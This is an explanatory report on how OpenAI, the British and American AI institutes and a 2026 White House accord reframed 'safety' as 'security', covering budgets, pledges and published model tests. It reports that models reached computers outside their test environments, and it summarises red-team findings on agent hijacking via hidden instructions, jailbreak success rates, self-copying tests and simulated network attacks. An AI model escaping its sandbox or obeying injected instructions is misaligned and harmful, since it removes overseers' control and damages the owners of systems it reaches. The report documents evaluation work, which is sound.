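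OpenAI gave no reason on the form. The new sentence is nearly word for word the one in the 2018 Charter, which never included "safely", so OpenAI may have been making the two texts match. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings from different years and found that "safely" first appeared in the one for 2022, which makes its deletion less dramatic than it sounds. The removal of the phrase about financial return is easier to interpret, because OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit corporation under the non-profit's control in October 2025.

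OpenAI took "safely" out of the mission statement on its tax form at around the time it accepted firmer duties about safety. Its safety obligations depend more on its Safety and Security Committee than on that form. The board set up the committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, which led critics to doubt its independence. Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. When the company restructured, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained promises that the committee would keep this power and that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions on safety and security.

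### What researchers found in OpenAI's public texts

The most thorough count of the words in an AI company's documents is *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a University of Illinois study of what OpenAI published from December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers collected 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications that used "ethics" or a related word. For some comparisons they used a larger set of 180 publications.

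Wilfley and colleagues used three methods. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one, and counted each concept year by year. They also had a program group short phrases by similarity of meaning, and then labelled the groups by hand. Finally, they read the texts that mentioned ethics to see what the word was doing there. These are some of their counts for the website:

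| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Trustworthy | 5 | 3 | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The researchers describe a fivefold rise in "safety" in 2023 and 2024. Their table suggests a larger one, since the count was six times its 2022 level in 2023 and almost eleven times that level in 2024. But these are raw counts, and OpenAI may have published more text in those years. Mentions of "trustworthy" rose even faster, from 3 to 51, so at least part of the increase is probably due to OpenAI writing more about all of these subjects after ChatGPT.

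Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) mentioned ethics, and 11 of those used the word once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. The word appeared in 17.2% of the research publications, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

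When the researchers mapped the phrases, "ethics" was never an organising category. On the website, topics such as security, governance and transparency clustered around safety. In the research publications, those topics were more distinct, and safety was one of several.

The phrases also show that "safety" came to refer to company procedures as well as a research problem. In 2019 it often referred to Safety Gym, OpenAI's software for testing whether a program could learn a task without doing damage. By 2023 and 2024 it appeared in phrases about risk and governance, such as "Safety and Security Committee", and in 2025 in phrases such as "safety testing". The meaning of "policy" changed even more. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense of a rule that a program learns for choosing its next action, but by 2023 it usually meant rules for people.

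Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that this favoured technical staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They call the result "ethics-washing", although OpenAI hardly used the word "ethics", because they argue that "safety" and "trust" now serve the same purpose. They also write that OpenAI "increasingly omits" the vocabulary of ethics, but their counts don't show a decline, because "ethics" was rare from the start and reached its highest figure in 2024.

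The study covers only OpenAI, and its authors call for research on other companies and on whether companies' statements match their technical practice. An article about a model's bias could also address an ethical problem without using the word "ethics". The study is therefore good evidence that OpenAI chose "safety" as its main public term, but much weaker evidence about what the company did for the people "ethics" was supposed to protect.

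### The White House accord of September 2026

A company seems to have written the first draft of the newest set of company promises, which carries the White House's name. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan (2026) reported that Politico's sources called him the pledge's chief architect, though two of them said that administration officials and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped shape the text.

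Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day of Trump's order on the new term. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed it, but neither company signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

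1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks involving cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

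Most of this is the language of corporate auditing. The text is called a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, so "responsible" has returned as a noun. The three named threats are the same as the "demonstrable risks" in Howard Lutnick's 2025 instructions to the American institute. Unlike those instructions, the text also mentions "alignment" and includes a promise that models will not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

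That promise followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached computers outside their test environments. Such a break-in is a safety failure for the company that built the model and a security failure for the computer's owner. The accord's wording covers it without requiring a choice between the two terms.

Two earlier pledges make it easier to see what the companies have added and left out:

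| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms | Safety, security and trust | Safety, severe risks and thresholds | Controls, audits and responsibilities |
| Societal harms | Research on risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Research on societal risks | No layer of their own |
| When to stop | No threshold | When a company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | No threshold in the four layers |
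| Outside checks | Some testing by outside experts | Companies explain how outsiders take part | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Company boards | No specific duty | General rules on internal accountability | An independent committee |

The accord is therefore stricter than the Seoul commitments about who checks a company's work, but less strict about what the company must do if those checks find a serious danger. A company that followed all four layers would have to "remediate" the danger, but would have no agreed point at which to stop training.

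None of the three pledges is law. When more companies joined the Biden administration's commitments, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". The 2026 signatories accepted only that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

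Its supporters disagreed about its purpose. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

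Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a model, what counts as "independent", or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore audit controls it had helped design, or agree to examine only a few. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open. Biden's order also left "trustworthy" undefined.

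The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due and each company will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. Some of this requires little change from OpenAI, which has had a board committee on safety since 2024. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies could hire them a month before there are any standards to audit against.

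## Did the money and staff follow the names?

Neither institute seems to have lost much money when it dropped "safety" from its name. The British institute receives about £66 million a year. The American one can receive up to $10 million, the same limit Congress set under the original name. The subjects the money pays for have changed more, though the sums involved are small.

Budget figures are easy to misread because governments announce the same money at several stages. A minister can promise a sum years ahead. In the United States, Congress can pass a law authorising spending, but that law only sets a limit, and Congress has to appropriate the money in another law. The American financial year starts in October, so "2026" in the American rows means the twelve months to September 2026.

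| Period | Name | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | | | |
| 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | £100 million in total | Promised as initial funding |
| From 2024–25 to the end of the decade | AI Safety Institute | The 2024–25 level every year | Promised, if the need remained |
| Current | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Annual budget |
| Spending review, June 2025 | AI Security Institute | £240 million in total | Promised |
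| **US** | | | |
| 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2027 | The same | $27 million | Requested by the administration |
| 2027 | The same | Up to $15 million | Recommended by a House committee |
| 2027–2032 | Center for AI Security and Innovation (proposed) | $20 million a year | Would be authorised by a bill that Congress has not passed |

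None of these figures shows what an institute actually spent.

### A steady budget in Britain

The first £100 million was start-up money with no yearly split, so it can't be compared with the current annual budget. The AI Security Institute gives that budget on its website, where it also lists "long-term resourcing commitments" and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It has over 100 technical staff, as well as teams for policy, operations and strategy.

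In June 2025, four months after the renaming, the government published a spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. It included £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review covered three years for some kinds of spending and four for others. Over three years, £240 million is £80 million a year, about a fifth more than £66 million. Over four years, it is £60 million a year, about a tenth less even before inflation. The institute's funding is therefore most safely described as roughly steady.

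The new name probably had little effect on the institute's funding. The science ministry's whole budget is to rise from £13.9 billion in 2025–26 to £16.5 billion in 2028–29, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. That is an average of 2.8% a year after inflation. The institute had also been promised stable funding when it was founded, so it might well have received a similar settlement as the AI Safety Institute.

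Ministers included the institute's £240 million in a £2 billion package for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, their programme for developing AI and spreading its use. The package also provided up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, about twice the institute's share. The institute kept its money, but most of the package went to building and using AI rather than examining it.

### From fairness grants to security grants

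British research grants changed more clearly. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, worth about £465,000, was ending when the institute changed its name.

The renamed institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research. The UK government offered up to £200,000 per project, so three maximum grants would cost more than the whole fairness scheme did. The institute now says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants.

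Researchers working on bias lost a small source of public money at about the time that researchers working on misuse gained a much larger one. This wasn't a direct transfer, because the fairness money had never been part of the institute's budget.

"Security" was also a loose description of what the new fund would pay for. The government's examples included preventing misuse, but also "protecting critical systems from failure", which engineers would normally call safety. A researcher could therefore apply for a security grant to study accidents, but research on a recruitment program that marks down women would have been harder to fit under that description.

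### The same $10 million in America

For 2026, the first full financial year after Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute, Congress kept the funding limit it had set in 2024. According to the statement that accompanied the funding law, quoted by the federal spending newsletter Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to receive at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for work through the renamed institute. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, by fedbudgetguy, reports that the House passed the law by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and that Trump signed it on 23 January 2026.

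The money available to the institute thus held steady after its first renaming, apart from inflation. NIST's AI programme as a whole grew slightly. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* compares its main research programmes:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for NIST's AI programme | $51 million | $56 million |
| Authorised positions in the AI programme | 81 | 93 |
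| Authorised positions in NIST's main research account | 2,675 | 2,450 |

NIST cut 225 positions from that account, about 8%, and AI was the only research programme in it to gain any. Quantum science, biotechnology, cyber security and basic measurement all lost some. These are authorised positions, whether or not they are filled, and NIST doesn't separate the institute's jobs from the rest of the AI programme. People have also left the institute, including the two directors who left in 2026.

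According to its 2025 accounts, NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI that year, about 75%, compared with 97% of its money for quantum science. It planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million. Slow hiring can't fully explain the gap, because the AI and quantum programmes had a similar share of their positions unfilled. The new administration's review of AI policy may have held up contracts, or NIST may have been late in signing them. NIST can therefore pay for much less work in a given year even when its appropriation looks steady.

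### The proposed cuts at NIST

A change of government explains the pressure on NIST's budget better than the institute's name does. For 2026, NIST (2025) requested $125 million less for its laboratory programmes than in 2024, and no federal money for a network that advises small manufacturers. In total, the administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by $325 million. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the administration justified the cut by accusing NIST of funding courses that promoted "a radical climate agenda", a complaint unrelated to AI safety.

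Congress rejected the cut and gave NIST $1.85 billion, about 60% more than in 2025, but members had reserved $663 million of it for particular projects, many of them outside NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing for the agency's advisers, shows that the money for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The laboratories had also received $857.2 million in 2024, the last full year under Biden, according to NIST. So the institute kept its $10 million while its parent agency had slightly less to spend on its laboratories.

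### One-eighth of the British budget

The American institute's $10 million is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The comparison is fair for the two institutes, but it overstates the gap between the two governments' efforts, because NIST also has $46 million a year for other AI work, some of which a British reader would expect the institute to do. But the British institute also has the use of public supercomputers that its £66 million doesn't have to cover. Britain is clearly ahead in staff, since its institute's technical team alone is larger than NIST's entire AI programme on paper.

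The British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, so the word explains little of the gap between them. Institutes that kept it aren't better funded. Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than the American institute's limit. Australia promised A$29.9 million to set up its own AI Safety Institute. Both sums are far smaller than the settlement for Britain's AI Security Institute. These are too few cases to prove anything, but they don't support the idea that the word "safety" attracts money or drives it away.

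### What the 2027 money would buy

For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the American institute's budget. NIST put the existing base at $11 million and requested another $16 million and 34 positions, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal gave the total as $28 million, apparently because they measured the increase before an adjustment for inflation.

This was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The administration proposed cutting quantum science by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million, and cyber security and privacy by $4.5 million. Having "security" in a programme's name therefore did not guarantee more money either.

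About $11 million of the extra $16 million would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign systems can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request would thus put money toward the administration's concern with political bias, with no equivalent sum for discrimination.

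The proposed jobs are more conventional. They include five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in cyber attack. Senior salaries are about $144,000 to $169,000. NIST expected the increase to let it publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, but it had stopped publishing such reports by August 2026.

Congress may provide less. In May the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million, and told NIST to use part of it for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The grants would help to stop chips from reaching countries such as China, but would not help with model testing. If they cost $5 million, the institute would have no more for its existing work than it had in 2026.

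The same committee recommended an extra $215 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on chips and many other goods. That increase is more than fourteen times the institute's whole allocation. Most of the bill's new money for national security would go to policing exports rather than examining AI models.

The Republican-led committee was less strict about wording than the administration. More than a year after NIST removed "AI safety" from its partner agreement, the committee used the heading "Open Source AI Safety" when it asked NIST for guidance on security risks such as malicious changes to a model and leaked data.

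Support for a larger budget is also fairly broad. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's work on "responsible innovation" in AI, including testing and security. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, also lobbied for more money. Jay Obernolte's bill includes $20 million a year, which is less than the administration requested for 2027. Roll Call reported that in June the House science committee also approved bills on tracing the origin of digital content and training people to build trustworthy AI. The first would bring back a subject NIST had dropped, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

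The less controversial name may have made it easier for the administration to request the increase. Officials justified it by citing American "marketplace dominance" and Trump's AI Action Plan, which would have been awkward reasons to expand an institute that still had its Biden-era name. But they also cited "rapidly expanding demands" for testing, which stronger models would have created whatever the institute was called.

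The third name, CAISSI, can't have affected any of these sums, because the administration made its request and the House committee responded months before Trump's order on "super intelligence". The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills for 2027 on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year.

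## Did the tests change with the names?

The subjects of the published tests changed less than the names did. Before they dropped "safety" from their names, both institutes were mainly testing models for help with weapons, skill at cyber attacks and autonomy, and neither had published much on bias. The larger changes were in America, where the US institute shifted the focus of its reports to Chinese models after it was first renamed. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports.

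### Published tests by subject

The table sorts the main published tests by what they measured, regardless of what the institute called them, so a test that measured several things appears more than once. It leaves out guidance and papers on method. DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are Chinese models made by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The last row covers only Chinese models because almost every leading model comes from outside Britain.

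| Subject | UK, before February 2025 | UK, since then | US, before June 2025 | US, since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Five unnamed models; Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | Frontier AI Trends Report | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | GLM-5.2 (only whether it refuses) |
| Cyber attack | The same models | Trends Report; DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | DeepSeek (two reports); Kimi K2 Thinking; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3; GLM-5.3 |
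| Autonomy and loss of control | The same models | Trends Report; tests of self-copying | Software and AI development by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Software engineering by Chinese models |
| Safeguards and hijacking | Five unnamed models; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trends Report; Kimi K3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 |
| Societal harms | Biased career advice | Persuasion; emotional reliance | None known | Agreement with Chinese government narratives |
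| Chinese models as the main subject | None known | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 | None known | All six reports named above |

"None known" is the weakest entry because most testing stays private. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 but published separate results for only a few. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the American institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests. Companies sometimes describe the results themselves, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it disclosed that the American institute had found two weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session.

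As the table shows, the American institute has published no test since June 2025 of how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although biosecurity is one of the "demonstrable risks" in its instructions. It may consider such results too sensitive to publish. It is still interested in the subject, since it released draft guidance on measuring this kind of help in November 2026.

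The table keeps the second American renaming in the same period because there is nothing to compare yet. NIST's incomplete list of the institute's work shows new guidance under the third name but no new model assessments. The name was only about two months old by early December.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one on OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests before the model's release and compared the results with those of older models. The Claude tests covered biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 tests covered all of these except safeguards.

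In one test, the American testers gave o1 a set of 40 public hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. The testers also tried publicly available jailbreaks on Claude and got past its safeguards in most cases.

The institutes had a safety reason to include software development, even though it looks like ordinary product testing. A model that can do AI research might help build its successors faster than people can check them. This is the closest either joint report came to addressing loss of control.

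The American institute was also working with the security agencies six months before "safety" was removed from its name. NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a fact sheet from November 2024, announced a taskforce led by the institute, with members from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies. They were to test models in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security and "conventional military capabilities".

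### How much bias testing was there to lose?

The British institute had published at least one piece of work on bias, a demonstration from around the time of its founding in which a language model gave different career advice to people of different classes and sexes. Of the work either institute has made public, this is the most similar to the case of a recruitment program that marks down women. But it was a demonstration rather than a regular test. Neither the joint reports on Claude and o1 nor the British institute's results from May 2024, which covered five unnamed models, had a section on bias. The American institute doesn't seem to have published any test of a model for bias under any of its names.

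Most of what the British institute's scientists had published would have fitted under either name. That record supports Ian Hogarth's claim that the institute had concentrated on security "from the start". It also makes Peter Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" more believable as a description of what the scientists did each day.

Excluding bias may still have made a difference. The British institute was only 15 months old when the government renamed it, and the government had promised tests for discrimination in its founding paper. Testers may have started with weapons and cyber attacks because those seemed more urgent. If an outsider now asks when the bias tests will appear, the AI Security Institute can reply that ministers took bias out of its remit.

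### What Britain published after the change

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British institute published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests, some from before the renaming and some from after. It had chapters on chemistry and biology, cyber attack, safeguards, loss of control and societal impacts. The models tested in early 2024 completed about a tenth of the cyber tasks that a beginner in the profession could manage, and those tested in late 2025 completed about half.

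The testers also measured how long it took them to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. It took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, but they found one for every system they tested. To assess the risk of losing control of models, they tracked whether models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers, such as buying computing power and getting past identity checks.

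The chapter on societal impacts covered how people use and depend on AI. In a survey of about 2,000 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. Institute researchers had helped run a persuasion study with nearly 77,000 participants, in which chatbots argued about hundreds of political issues. The techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

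This work tests whether a chatbot can change people's minds, not whether it favours a political party or treats women worse than men. So the British institute kept studying what models say to people, within the limits Kyle had set.

### Chinese government narratives

The American institute went further and tested models' political views. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Most measured ordinary abilities such as programming and mathematics, or resistance to attack:

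- **Hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey than the leading American ones.
- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Political narratives.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

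The hijacking test continued work from before the renaming. In January 2025, the institute had published new attacks that raised the success rate of hijacking an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The political test was new and followed from the AI Action Plan's instruction to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

CAISI repeated the political test in November 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, with more questions and in four languages. It measured the share of party talking points the model agreed with in each answer, and called the average a "CCP alignment score". The score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. An American using the model in English would therefore have seen much less of this material than someone using it in Chinese.

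Questions about a model's speech had returned in America as a security matter, with NIST presenting censorship as a possible risk to national security alongside the models' weakness against hackers. But the method closely resembles a test for bias, since somebody has to write the questions, decide which answers are slanted, and count them. Kyle had said that politicians, rather than the British institute's staff, should make such decisions.

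That objection is weaker for false party narratives, because a tester can check them against the historical record. Testers could also check for discrimination by giving a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. The American institute has shown that it can build this kind of test, so it lacks one for discrimination because it has given other work priority.

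Political testing then disappeared from the institute's published assessments. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July contain no such score, and the Kimi K3 report covers only cyber attacks. The institute hasn't explained why. It may still run the test privately, and the 2027 budget request suggests the administration is still interested in the subject.

### Later tests of Chinese models

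Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the 2025 results to announce that "American AI dominates". The institute's later reports are drier and include some findings that favour the Chinese models. In 2025, an American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of the seven benchmarks the institute could compare, according to CAISI (2026).

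The institute estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine results from different benchmarks, it treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model completes the task is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. The institute then converts the scores to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260 and V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of completing any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

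DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The institute chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public tasks, so its estimate is more reliable.

The next report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), had sections on general ability, cyber attack, hijacking and safeguards. The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten technical tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Its safeguards seem to have responded more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work.

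In July the two institutes worked together again, this time to assess Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and a few days before its weights were due to become public. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

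| Model | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models did so in six or seven. These results show that a model due for free download could attack a small, badly defended company without human help, once somebody had got it inside. They don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company, because the network in the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

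The AI Security Institute also ran its own cyber tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It chose them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in cyber attack when it came out. The British and American institutes now publish similar tests of the same models, even though the British one has "security" in its name and the American one had "standards and innovation".

The tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, are even better evidence that names matter little to the tests. The American institute published its assessment on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), and simple techniques got them past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but reached much the same conclusion about the model's abilities as the institute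 did. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Japan's institute defines "safety" broadly, but it too chose to test for cyberattack capabilities when a model that was strong at hacking became freely available.

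### The network's joint tests

The international network of institutes ran its first joint test in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and a type of "hallucination" in which a model adds claims that aren't in the text it was given to work from. None of these is a weapons or cyber risk. The institutes wanted to find out whether they could get the same results from the same test, and NIST reported that even small differences in method could change the scores.

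The next exercise, before the Paris summit of February 2025, was closer to what people usually mean by safety testing. Members tried harmful requests on two models in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Later that year they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attack. By then Britain and America had renamed their institutes, but the network had not yet changed its name. Discrimination was not a main subject of any of the three exercises.

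In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, which it presented at its meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the four parts of this guidance for independent evaluators: choosing a goal and suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping good records while fixing errors. Getting the best performance is important when testing for dangerous abilities, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make a capable model look harmless.

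The document builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST had opened for comment until the end of March, so the Americans were still influencing how others test.

Members also published separate articles on questions they hadn't settled. Canada's AI Safety Institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withhold details such as successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons. It made this argument just after the White House had reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing its results.

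### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which made security agencies responsible for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring those abilities. The director of the NSA decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

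Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some news reports described this, not quite accurately, as 30 days before public release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any licence or approval requirement for new models.

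The voluntary terms resulted from a dispute. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. His adviser David Sacks then secured the 30-day period and the voluntary approach, despite opposition from officials who wanted mandatory testing. The Democratic congressman Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

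The word "safety" does not appear in the order. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety under Biden to AI security. The Service's example of security was protecting AI from cyber attacks, but the classified tests measure how well a model could attack other people's computers.

The 2026 order's narrower scope matters more than the missing word. Biden's 2023 order covered models that might help with weapons, enable cyber attacks or evade human control. The 2026 order covers models based only on their cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing a biological virus would not be a covered frontier model.

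The White House's explanation of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents it as a balance between innovation and national security. The explanation doesn't mention the institute, and the order doesn't name it, though officials must consult the director of NIST, the institute's parent agency. The omission is odd because the institute was already testing frontier models and had just signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

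### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. The reported reason was fear that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The institute could continue testing and share its findings inside the government.

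The White House has not publicly explained the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group work that the institute was already doing. The month before, the Commerce Department had removed its web page about the new testing agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

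Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. In a letter to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, he asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". Senator Budd's office (2026) supported a role for the NSA but argued that publishing the results helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The reports on Chinese models continued. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s story, and the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. The statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research", in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, is therefore too broad. Either the pause was short or it didn't apply to Chinese models.

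The last public American government report devoted to an American model covered o1 and came out in December 2024, long before the halt. The institute's reports on Chinese models include some results for newer American models as a comparison. An appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment shows that Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the possible goals on a test of building exploits, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. The testers had switched off the companies' outer safeguards to measure what the American models could do.

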